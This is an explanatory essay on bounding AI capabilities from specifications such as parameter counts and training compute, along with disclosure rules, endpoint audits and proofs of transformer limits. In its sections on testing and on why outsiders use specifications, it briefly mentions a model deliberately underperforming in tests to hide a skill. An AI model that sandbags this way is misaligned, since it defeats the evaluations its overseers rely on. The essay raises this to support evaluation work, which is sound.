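# Bounding an AI System's Capabilities from Its Published Specifications

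## What does it mean to bound a system's capabilities from its specifications?

Bounding an AI system's capabilities from its specifications means working out what the system can or cannot do from stated facts about how its makers built or equipped it, rather than from measurements of what it does. These facts might include the number of parameters in a language model, the amount of computing used to train it, the text it learned from, the sensors on a robot, or the tools a chatbot can call. A capability is something a system can do under some realistic way of using it, whether or not it usually does. An upper bound is a claim that the system cannot exceed a stated level on a stated task, and a lower bound is a claim that it can reach at least a stated level.

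Regulators reason from specifications to capabilities when they attach legal duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. A buyer does the same when they read a data sheet and conclude that a gadget is too simple to do much. Developers publish only some of the relevant facts, so outsiders often have to work from estimates.

### Models, systems and the stages of training

Parameter counts and training compute describe a model, but questions about capability usually concern a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) defines a model as trained parameters plus an architecture, which specifies the calculations that use those parameters. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The paper's review found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model" and related terms, which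 often left the boundary between the two unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other software.

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. A language model handles text as tokens, which the *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) defines as the segments into which software breaks a document before training. Many tokens are shorter than a word. The training set in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

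Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text or other data. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The border between the stages is a convention. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* points out that a developer with three training stages can choose which of them to count as pretraining.

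Post-training can change a model greatly without changing its headline specifications. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, the following month. R1 has the same architecture and parameter count as V3 but received further training, mostly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the main round of reinforcement learning took roughly 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, less than a fifth of what V3's pretraining took. R1 performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, on the benchmarks where both had scores.

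Inference compute is the computing used to run a trained model, for example for long reasoning or many attempts at one problem. Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), writes a system's total compute as the sum of pretraining, post-training and deployment compute. Adding parameters increases the compute needed for training and for every later run, because each run uses them. Letting the model reason for ten times as long has no direct effect on pretraining compute. A published figure for training compute therefore doesn't determine how much compute a user may later use on a hard question.

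The last of these is the scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or cooperating copies. An AI agent that browses the web and edits files is a model inside a scaffold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. A parameter count does not measure post-training or computing at the time of use.

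### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The standard estimate needs two figures:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeats. The six comes from a count of operations that Kaplan and colleagues set out. As a token passes forward through the network, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. A backward pass then works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, which takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter. The count leaves out the operations that relate each token to the others in its context, which are a small share of the total unless the passages are very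 long for the size of the model.

For DeepSeek-V3, the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data. So:

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The formula uses the smaller parameter count because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 parallel blocks, called routed experts, and each token passes through only 8 of them, along with one shared expert that handles every token. The other routed experts do no arithmetic for that token. Epoch AI calculates that the routed experts hold 653 billion of the parameters. Each token uses one thirty-second of those, about 20 billion, plus the roughly 18 billion parameters outside the routed experts, which comes close to the reported 37 billion. Using the total of 671 billion instead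 would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eighteen times too much.

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) supports this use of active parameters. Across all the mixture-of-experts designs in its experiment, the ratio between a detailed count of operations and the shortcut estimate stayed close to one, and it got closer as the models grew. So total parameter count can be a poor guide to training compute. In a table of open models in *UberWeb* (2026), Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and an estimated 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Qwen3-8B has a fiftieth as many parameters but took more compute, 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

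The same number can also be estimated from the hardware. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining. Epoch AI assumes that each chip has a peak speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, those hours would have allowed about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the chips must have run at about 23% of their peak. That is low but believable, since a mixture-of-experts model has to move a lot of data between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, large training runs typically reach 30–50%. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed that range would have estimated 4 to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, up to about twice the better estimate.

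Errors of this size are common in compute estimates. Epoch AI considers even its "confident" estimates accurate only to within a factor of three in either direction, and its "speculative" ones, including GPT-4's, to within a factor of about 31. When almost nothing about a model is public, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its compute from its benchmark scores. Such an estimate is a measurement of the model's behaviour, so using it to predict the same model's scores would be circular. Epoch AI advises excluding these estimates from any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute.

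### The form of the inference

A specification has no consequences for capability until someone adds a general claim that connects the two. That claim is the linking assumption. With invented numbers, the whole inference looks like this:

- Specification: model M took 10²³ FLOP to train.
- Linking assumption: no model that took 10²³ FLOP or less to train can score above 60% on exam T.
- Conclusion: M cannot score above 60% on exam T.

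If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, so any error must be in the premises. Linking assumptions vary widely in strength. A few are close to mathematics, such as a proof that a certain architecture cannot carry out a certain calculation in a single pass. Most are generalisations from earlier models, such as a curve fitted to test scores against training compute. These generalisations have exceptions, so conclusions drawn from them are only probable. If 95% of past models with M's training compute scored below 60%, an analyst may give M about the same odds of doing so, provided that M resembles those models. It may well not, since people tend to ask about a particular model because something about it seems unusual.

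For an upper bound, the linking assumption has to hold for the best model anyone could make with the stated resources, and for a lower bound, it has to hold for the worst. Developers can waste a great deal of compute on poor data or a botched training run, so a lower bound from training compute also depends on the assumption that the developer was competent.

### Why ruling out is harder than ruling in

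Watching a system do a task is usually a better way to establish a lower bound on its capabilities than inferring one from its specifications. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success in testing shows the system can do at least that much. They add that this success may not carry over to different tasks in the real world. One genuine demonstration is still enough to establish the lower bound for the task tested.

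Ruling out a capability requires accounting for every realistic way of using the system. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes what a developer would have to show to make an "inability argument", the claim that a system is too weak to cause unacceptable harm even without restrictions. Testers must find the strategies that users or the system itself might pursue, and devise proxy tasks that anyone pursuing them must be able to do. The system must fail those tasks even after training on them. Such training must also reliably bring out any ability the system has, the system must stay incapable as people modify it, and the testers must be about as inventive as the people they worry about. If any of these premises is false, failing the tasks is weak evidence that the system is incapable.

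Elicitation is the effort to draw out a system's best performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that some way of improving a model's performance on a task will always remain. The paper's working standard is the effort that a motivated bad actor would make. Barnett and Thiergart give an example of how much performance elicitation can miss. In one set of cybersecurity tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when given several.

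Whether testing can ever yield an upper bound depends largely on whether further training reliably brings out hidden ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that it might for skills people can demonstrate, since testers can supply examples to train on, but no such examples exist for a skill that no human has. That seems right, and it allows modest claims that a system can't do a familiar task, as long as they state the test conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) applies the same requirement to any claim about capability, because a claim that omits the prompts, tools and scaffold is only about one test set-up. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) goes further and treats capability as "elicited, not intrinsic". It follows that a developer's own test results are lower bounds, and that the developer should publish them as such.

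### Why outsiders use specifications

Bounding capabilities from specifications is attractive partly because an assumption linking the two, if true, covers every way of using a system, so nobody has to try each prompt and scaffold. A model can also hide a skill by deliberately underperforming in a test, but this doesn't change its parameter count or the amount of computing used to create it.

Working from specifications is also often the only option. Outsiders may have no access to the system, or only to a restricted version. Bengio, Clare and colleagues say that public knowledge of how most advanced models are built and tested is limited, particularly for systems that companies use only internally. The system may also not exist yet. Barnett and Thiergart observe that testers can interact with an existing model but have to infer a future model's abilities from earlier models. A planned training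 budget, however, may be public months before there is anything to test.

### Where the inference can break

The inference can go wrong at four points. The examples below are invented.

1. The specification is false or incomplete. *A company lists its assistant as an 8-billion-parameter model and omits the much larger model to which its servers pass difficult questions.*
2. The linking assumption was never true. *An analyst declares that no model under 10 billion parameters can play a decent game of chess, unaware that a hobbyist's far smaller model, trained only on chess games, has been doing so for a year.*
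3. The linking assumption was true and has gone out of date. *A ministry's handbook still gives 10²⁵ FLOP as the least that a model needs to pass a licensing exam, two years after better training data brought the exam within reach of models with a tenth of that.*
4. The system changed after someone wrote the specification. *A warehouse robot ships with a small onboard model and no network connection, and an update eight months later links it to a large model in a data centre.*

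A bound can fail in several ways, and each requires different evidence to detect. An outsider can test a doubtful specification against other published facts, as with DeepSeek's chip-hours. If an assumption linking specifications to capabilities was never true, there should be counterexamples among the models that existed when it was made. If it has gone out of date, only newer models will contradict it, so someone has to keep repeating the comparison. A mathematical proof doesn't go out of date in this way, though it may stop applying if the developer changes the architecture. To account for changes to a system, an outsider needs a dated specification and some record of updates.

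An analyst who is 90% sure that the inference holds at each of the four points, and who treats the points as independent, should be only about 66% sure that the argument is sound. If the argument fails, the conclusion might still be true for some other reason, but the specification would no longer support it.

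## Which specifications do developers publish, and can they be relied on?

Developers of open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, publish much more about how they built their models than developers of closed models do. Anyone with the files can count the parameters and read off the architecture, including how many experts a mixture-of-experts model has and how many of them handle each token. Users of a closed model can only send prompts to a company's servers and see the replies, so any figure for the model's size or training is either the developer's statement or an outsider's estimate.

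### What developers publish

Closed developers used to publish more about their models. Thompson (2026), who maintains a table of more than 800 language models, dates the change to about 2023, when DeepMind stopped publishing detailed training papers. In March 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and data from its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety.

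OpenAI has since released both open-weight and closed models. It released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, so anyone can confirm that the model has 116.8 billion parameters, with 5.1 billion active for each token. Thompson can only estimate the size of GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024, at 200 billion parameters. Some open-weight models are now far larger than either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token.

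A model's files are the same size whether the developer trained it on one trillion tokens or thirty, so even someone who downloads the model has to take the developer's word for the amount of training data. Thompson lists 33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining under the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. Of the formula's two inputs, an outsider can check the parameter count (N) against the files but not the token count (D).

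For a closed model, the main public document is usually the system card, a report released alongside the model that mostly covers test results and safeguards. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 describes the training data only by broad type, such as public internet data and material from partners. It gives more detail about the system, including that a router sends each question to one of several models. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 describes its training data in similar terms and adds a cut-off date for the internet portion. Neither card gives a parameter count or the amount of training compute. Companies do publish which inputs a model accepts, how much text it can take in at once and which tools it can call, since customers need these facts to build products.

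Developers' training compute figures were still missing in December 2026. The timeline of leading models in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) contains no training compute figure that came directly from the developer.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies and found an average score of 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use the finished models, and what effects that use has.

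Part of the fall since 2024 probably comes from changes in the index. The team rewrote the indicators and assessed several companies for the first time, including xAI. It also had to gather the information itself for six companies, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. But some companies did disclose less than before. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that training its model took 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP. A year later it gave no compute figure, although it still finished among the top three.

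Companies with open-weight flagship models do not always score high on the index. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, well below the mean for all companies. A company with a low total may still publish useful specifications, because the index also covers matters such as usage policies and whistleblower protection. DeepSeek, for example, published enough about V3 for outsiders to estimate its training compute in two different ways. The individual indicators are therefore more useful than the total for bounding a capability. However, the compute indicator measures only whether a company discloses an amount, not whether that amount is correct.

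### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on the architecture, parameter count, training process, data and training compute. They must give it to the EU's AI Office or national regulators on request. They must also give companies that build products on a model a shorter set of facts, which includes the architecture and parameter count but not the training compute. The public sees only a summary of the training content, and the official template asks for the amount of text as a broad range. Developers of free and open-source models are mostly exempt from the documentation duties but must still publish the summary.

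In the United States, the duties come from individual states and mostly concern safety practices. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, covering details such as the model's release date, languages, output types and intended uses. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can. Developers must report serious safety incidents to a state office. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to the state.

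A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets, including the sources, the approximate number of data points and the period in which they collected the data. None of these three state laws requires developers to publish a parameter count or the amount of training compute. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports the state laws on safety practices but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough because the technology is moving so fast.

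An official at the AI Office can therefore start from a developer's own figures, which a journalist asking the same question has to estimate.

### Estimating compute from hardware

When a developer does not publish the parameters and tokens, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the hardware:

C ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves in practice.

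Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI reported that the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, which means 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip or the equivalent spread over many. A V100 has a peak speed of 125 × 10¹² operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so:

C ≈ 2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

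For ImageGPT, OpenAI stated only the chip-days. Epoch AI inferred the 16-bit number format from the developer and the year. The format matters because chips work faster with shorter numbers. For MedBERT, which was trained for a week on a single V100, Epoch AI says that uncertainty about the format could change the estimate by a factor of four. The utilisation assumption matters less: using 50% instead of 30% raises the ImageGPT estimate to about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP.

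Epoch AI gives its estimates 90% confidence intervals that extend a factor of 3, 10 or about 31 in either direction. It uses the factor of 10 when important details are ambiguous, and the factor of 31 when even the hardware and training time are largely guesses. The top of the widest interval is nearly 1,000 times the bottom.

An upper bound on capability has to allow for the highest plausible estimate of training compute. If the best estimate for a model is 10²⁵ FLOP but could be off by a factor of up to 31, an analyst who wants to rule out a capability must consider what a developer could achieve with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

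Ritchie reports that half the models are missing from Our World in Data's chart of training compute because researchers could not estimate a figure, and that most of these are frontier models. Almost every leading model of the past year lacks even a rough estimate. Thompson and others also estimate undisclosed parameter counts from clues such as prices and factual recall, but those estimates have wide margins of error too.

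### Whether the served model matches its specification

Even an accurate specification of a model may not describe the system that answers a customer's request. Many companies host open-weight models and sell access to them. A host can save money by quantizing the model, or storing its parameters at lower precision. It can also train the model further or set it up incorrectly.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, examined 31 of these services, known as endpoints, which nine companies ran in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had released. The output of 11 endpoints differed from that of Meta's weights.

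The researchers sent the same prompts to each endpoint and to their own copy of the model, with settings that make the replies vary at random. They then compared pairs of replies to the same prompt and counted the positions at which both had the same character. From the average counts they calculated a distance:

distance = (matches within the reference replies) + (matches within the endpoint's replies) − 2 × (matches between the two sets)

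If the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, replies should match across the two sets about as often as within them, so the distance should be close to zero. In one task, the models continued 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages, with an average of ten replies per passage. The two smaller Llama models also received coding problems and general instructions. Because hosts commonly run models with 16-bit numbers, the researchers flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision model and a 16-bit version. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

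All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Some differences were large. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as Llama-3 8B differs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Only Fireworks and Together disclosed changes that could affect the output, and all of Together's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded Together, but according to the paper, no provider learned of the research before its public release.

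Failing this test doesn't mean that a model is worse, because on the coding problems the distance between two versions was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. Passing doesn't prove a match either. When the researchers tested models they had deliberately altered, the median detection rate was 77%, and it was lower when they compared characters, as they had to with the commercial endpoints. The results are also more than two years old. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measures how services that offer the same open-weight model differ, but does not claim to show that every endpoint runs identical weights.

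The effect on a bound depends on what the host has changed. Quantization tends to make a model somewhat less capable, so it is more likely to invalidate a lower bound than an upper one. Further training could add a skill the original lacked, and replacing the model with a stronger one could invalidate an upper bound entirely.

Outsiders cannot run the same comparison on a closed model, because they have no reference weights. They can compare an endpoint's replies with its earlier replies, which may show that something has changed but not what. Hardware specifications can also omit components. Google, for example, left a microphone out of the published specifications of a home alarm system.

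### Publishing training compute, and reasons for withholding it

Ritchie argues that companies should publish the training compute of each model. They already know the figures, because they need them for regulatory reporting, and could release them within a day. In Ritchie's account, AI progress comes from more compute and from better methods of designing and training models. More compute requires chip factories, data centres and electricity grids, which take time to build. Better methods face far fewer physical limits, so progress from them could be much faster. Without compute figures, outsiders cannot tell how much each source contributes. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, an Our World in Data article written with Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina, Bachler (2026) argues that publication should be compulsory.

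Published training compute figures would also improve inferences about capability. A curve fitted to test scores and training compute must leave out models whose compute is unknown, which are mostly the newest and strongest. The curve may therefore go out of date without anyone outside the companies being able to tell.

However, the figures would need a common definition, because two companies could do the same work and report quite different totals. Wan and colleagues use one indicator for the final training run and another for all the compute that goes into building a model, including experiments. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately from pretraining, and does not give extra weight to operations on longer numbers, which may be worth more.

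Developers' main reason for secrecy is competition. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, unusual access to its internal records. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access lasted from 12 August to 29 October but did not let METR try unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own description of the access, which lists data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute in each domain. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

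METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public cannot see it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

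Brinsa reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. If that is right, a capability bound fitted to earlier models may now be too low for a given amount of compute. An outsider would need Anthropic's compute figures to work out by how much.

Brinsa also describes a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In a public report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the confidential version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. The public statement was compatible with the confidential one but left out most of the uncertainty.

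In November, a UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on grounds of commercial sensitivity in a letter headed *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), replying for the committee under the same heading, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that a reason not to publish material doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. That seems right, unless Anthropic has reason to expect a leak.

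The competitive argument is also weaker for a single compute total than for the details of a training method. Rivals can use a total to estimate roughly how much a company spent on a model, but not to learn how to build one. The total may still have some commercial value. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when OpenAI published its pretraining losses in 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

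Some companies have begun to publish related figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such measures from inside the company. A company-wide allocation cannot simply replace a named model's training compute in an estimate of capability. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, with third-party auditors verifying the reports. Auditors with that access could probably also check a developer's compute total for an individual model.

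## What can be proved impossible from a model's architecture?

The strongest way to rule out a capability is to prove that no model with a certain architecture can have it, whatever its parameter values. Such a proof doesn't go out of date, but it holds only for the architecture and method of use it covers. People have applied such results too broadly since the early days of neural networks.

### The perceptron and XOR

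Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 if not. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed the limits of such networks in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The best-known limit is that a perceptron of this simplest form cannot compute XOR, or "exclusive or", which equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

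Suppose that a perceptron with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t could compute XOR. It would have to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 give 1, so w₁ > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

The two middle conditions add up to w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition. No such weights exist, so no training method could find them.

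Adding a layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and a final unit outputs 1 if the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew this, but many readers took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general, and it helped discourage US agencies from funding them. The pessimism had some basis, since nobody in 1969 had a good way to train networks with several layers. But this limit came from the training methods of the time, and researchers later overcame it with backpropagation, which trains such networks using backward passes.

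### A single pass through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer has a fixed stack of layers, each of which processes all the tokens at once and lets each position use information from others. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰.

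A circuit, in this context, is a network of simple gates that turns a string of input bits into an answer of 0 or 1. Its depth is the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits can solve it for every input length n under these conditions:

- The depth stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.
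- Each gate may take any number of inputs and may count them, for example by outputting 1 if at least half of them are 1.
- One simple procedure can write out the circuit for any n.

In plain terms, TC⁰ contains the problems that a large group of workers could solve in a fixed number of rounds, all working at once in each round. Multiplying two long numbers is one of them.

The proof replaces each layer of the transformer with a small circuit of fixed depth that does the same arithmetic. Since the number of layers doesn't grow with the input, neither does the depth of the whole circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal assume the numbers inside the model have at most about log n bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to numbers far more precise than any real model uses.

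One problem the theorem might exclude involves five cups in a row and a list of n instructions, each of which rearranges them. The problem is to decide whether the whole list returns every cup to its starting place. The order of the instructions matters, so counting them isn't enough. Theorists believe that this problem lies outside TC⁰, but this depends on an unproved assumption, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. NC¹ is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth may grow with the logarithm of n. The cups problem is among the hardest in NC¹, so if TC⁰ contained it, the two classes would be equal.

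*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) states that it is still unknown whether TC⁰ equals even P, the seemingly much larger class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In November 2026, Anthropic published a long-sought proof that VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of problems for arithmetic circuits, those that add and multiply. But *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that ordinary circuits may be much more powerful than arithmetic circuits, and that the proof offers no technique for separating the traditional classes.

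An exclusion of this kind holds only if its assumption is true. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists results that lost their support because researchers had derived them from the hypothesis. The transformer theorem doesn't depend on this hypothesis, but the case shows that an assumption can go unrefuted for a quarter of a century and still be false.

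It also shows that such mathematics may mean little for real inputs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold.

The transformer theorem has a similar gap. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that it applies only to large enough inputs, and it doesn't give the length at which a particular model must fail. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a model with a fixed number of layers must fail at the cups problem on long enough inputs, but those may be longer than anyone would give it. Each layer can in principle combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, which halves the number left, so 20 layers would be enough for 2²⁰ instructions, or about a million.

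One impossibility result does not depend on any unproved assumption. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a transformer's internal numbers have a fixed number of bits, as they do in practice, a single pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no counting gates. Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ does not contain parity, the problem of telling whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. Parity extends XOR, which a single-layer perceptron cannot solve, to many inputs. On long enough strings, these transformers cannot solve parity in a single pass. In the paper's experiments, however, a transformer with one layer was enough for parity.

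### Writing out intermediate steps

Merrill and Sabharwal noted that their theorem does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as chatbots do. A language model produces one token per pass, and each token is added to the input for the next pass. If the model writes intermediate results (a chain of thought) before its answer, later passes can use them.

Here is how a model could find the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1:

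1. It copies the first bit and writes 1.
2. It combines that 1 with the second bit, 0, and writes 1.
3. It combines that 1 with the third bit, 1, and writes 0.
4. It combines that 0 with the fourth bit, 1, and writes 1, so the number of 1s is odd.

Each pass computes at most one XOR of two bits, and the written tokens store the running result, so the string can be any length. The model can solve the cups problem the same way if it writes down the arrangement after each instruction.

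Li and colleagues proved more generally that a transformer can imitate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens. At each step, attention fetches the values of one gate's two inputs, the rest of the network computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as a token. The token is then fed back as input, so the model can use all its layers again to compute the next gate. This would explain why, in an earlier experiment, a model that wrote a row of dots before answering did no better than one that answered directly, since the dots take up passes but carry no results forward.

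Li and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch to give the final position of the cups in the cups problem. The models solved it well with written steps, but without them accuracy was mostly about 20%, chance level for five options. Written steps also give a model more to learn from. To control for this, the researchers trained some models to predict the intermediate results without being able to read them back, and those models still mostly did no better than chance.

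How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) derives the limits for chains of different lengths. The last row of the table below comes from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
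| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading of the input, including the cups problem, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a computer can calculate |

Very short chains add little because there are so few of them. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are only n possible chains of log₂ n tokens, so a circuit can try them all in parallel without becoming deeper.

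The results on what chains of thought make possible show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Most also assume an idealised form of attention. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, Jiang and colleagues removed this assumption for unlimited chains in 2026 by proving that transformers with softmax attention, the kind used in real models, can carry out any computation. The survey also reports that in 2025 Bavandpour and colleagues calculated the minimum chain length that various standard problems require. Splitting the work into many short attempts may not avoid this minimum, since *Let Me Think!* (2025) shows that one long chain can be worth exponentially many short ones.

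For an outsider, the number of tokens a model may write before answering can matter more than its number of layers. But that number does not always limit the model's sequential steps, because a developer can add steps without written tokens by running the same layers repeatedly on the model's internal values. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of steps.

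### The compounding-error argument

Some arguments look like impossibility proofs but depend on an assumption about how models behave. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that any model that writes one token at a time must fail on long outputs. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) gives a 2022 paper by LeCun as the most-cited statement of the idea. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the output outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

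P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000 tokens, or about 700 words, this gives a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000. LeCun accepts that training can reduce e, but under the formula this only delays failure. If e were a hundred times smaller, the probability would be about as low at 100,000 tokens.

The arithmetic is correct, but it needs two assumptions. The first is that errors are independent, so the chance of a mistake is the same at every token, whatever came before. LeCun states this assumption next to the formula in his slides for a talk at New York University, which PPC Land describes in *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

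The formula also assumes that no mistake can be corrected. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) describes this as a picture in which the model "never gets to revise". Real models can write a wrong line and then correct it, so the final answer may still be right.

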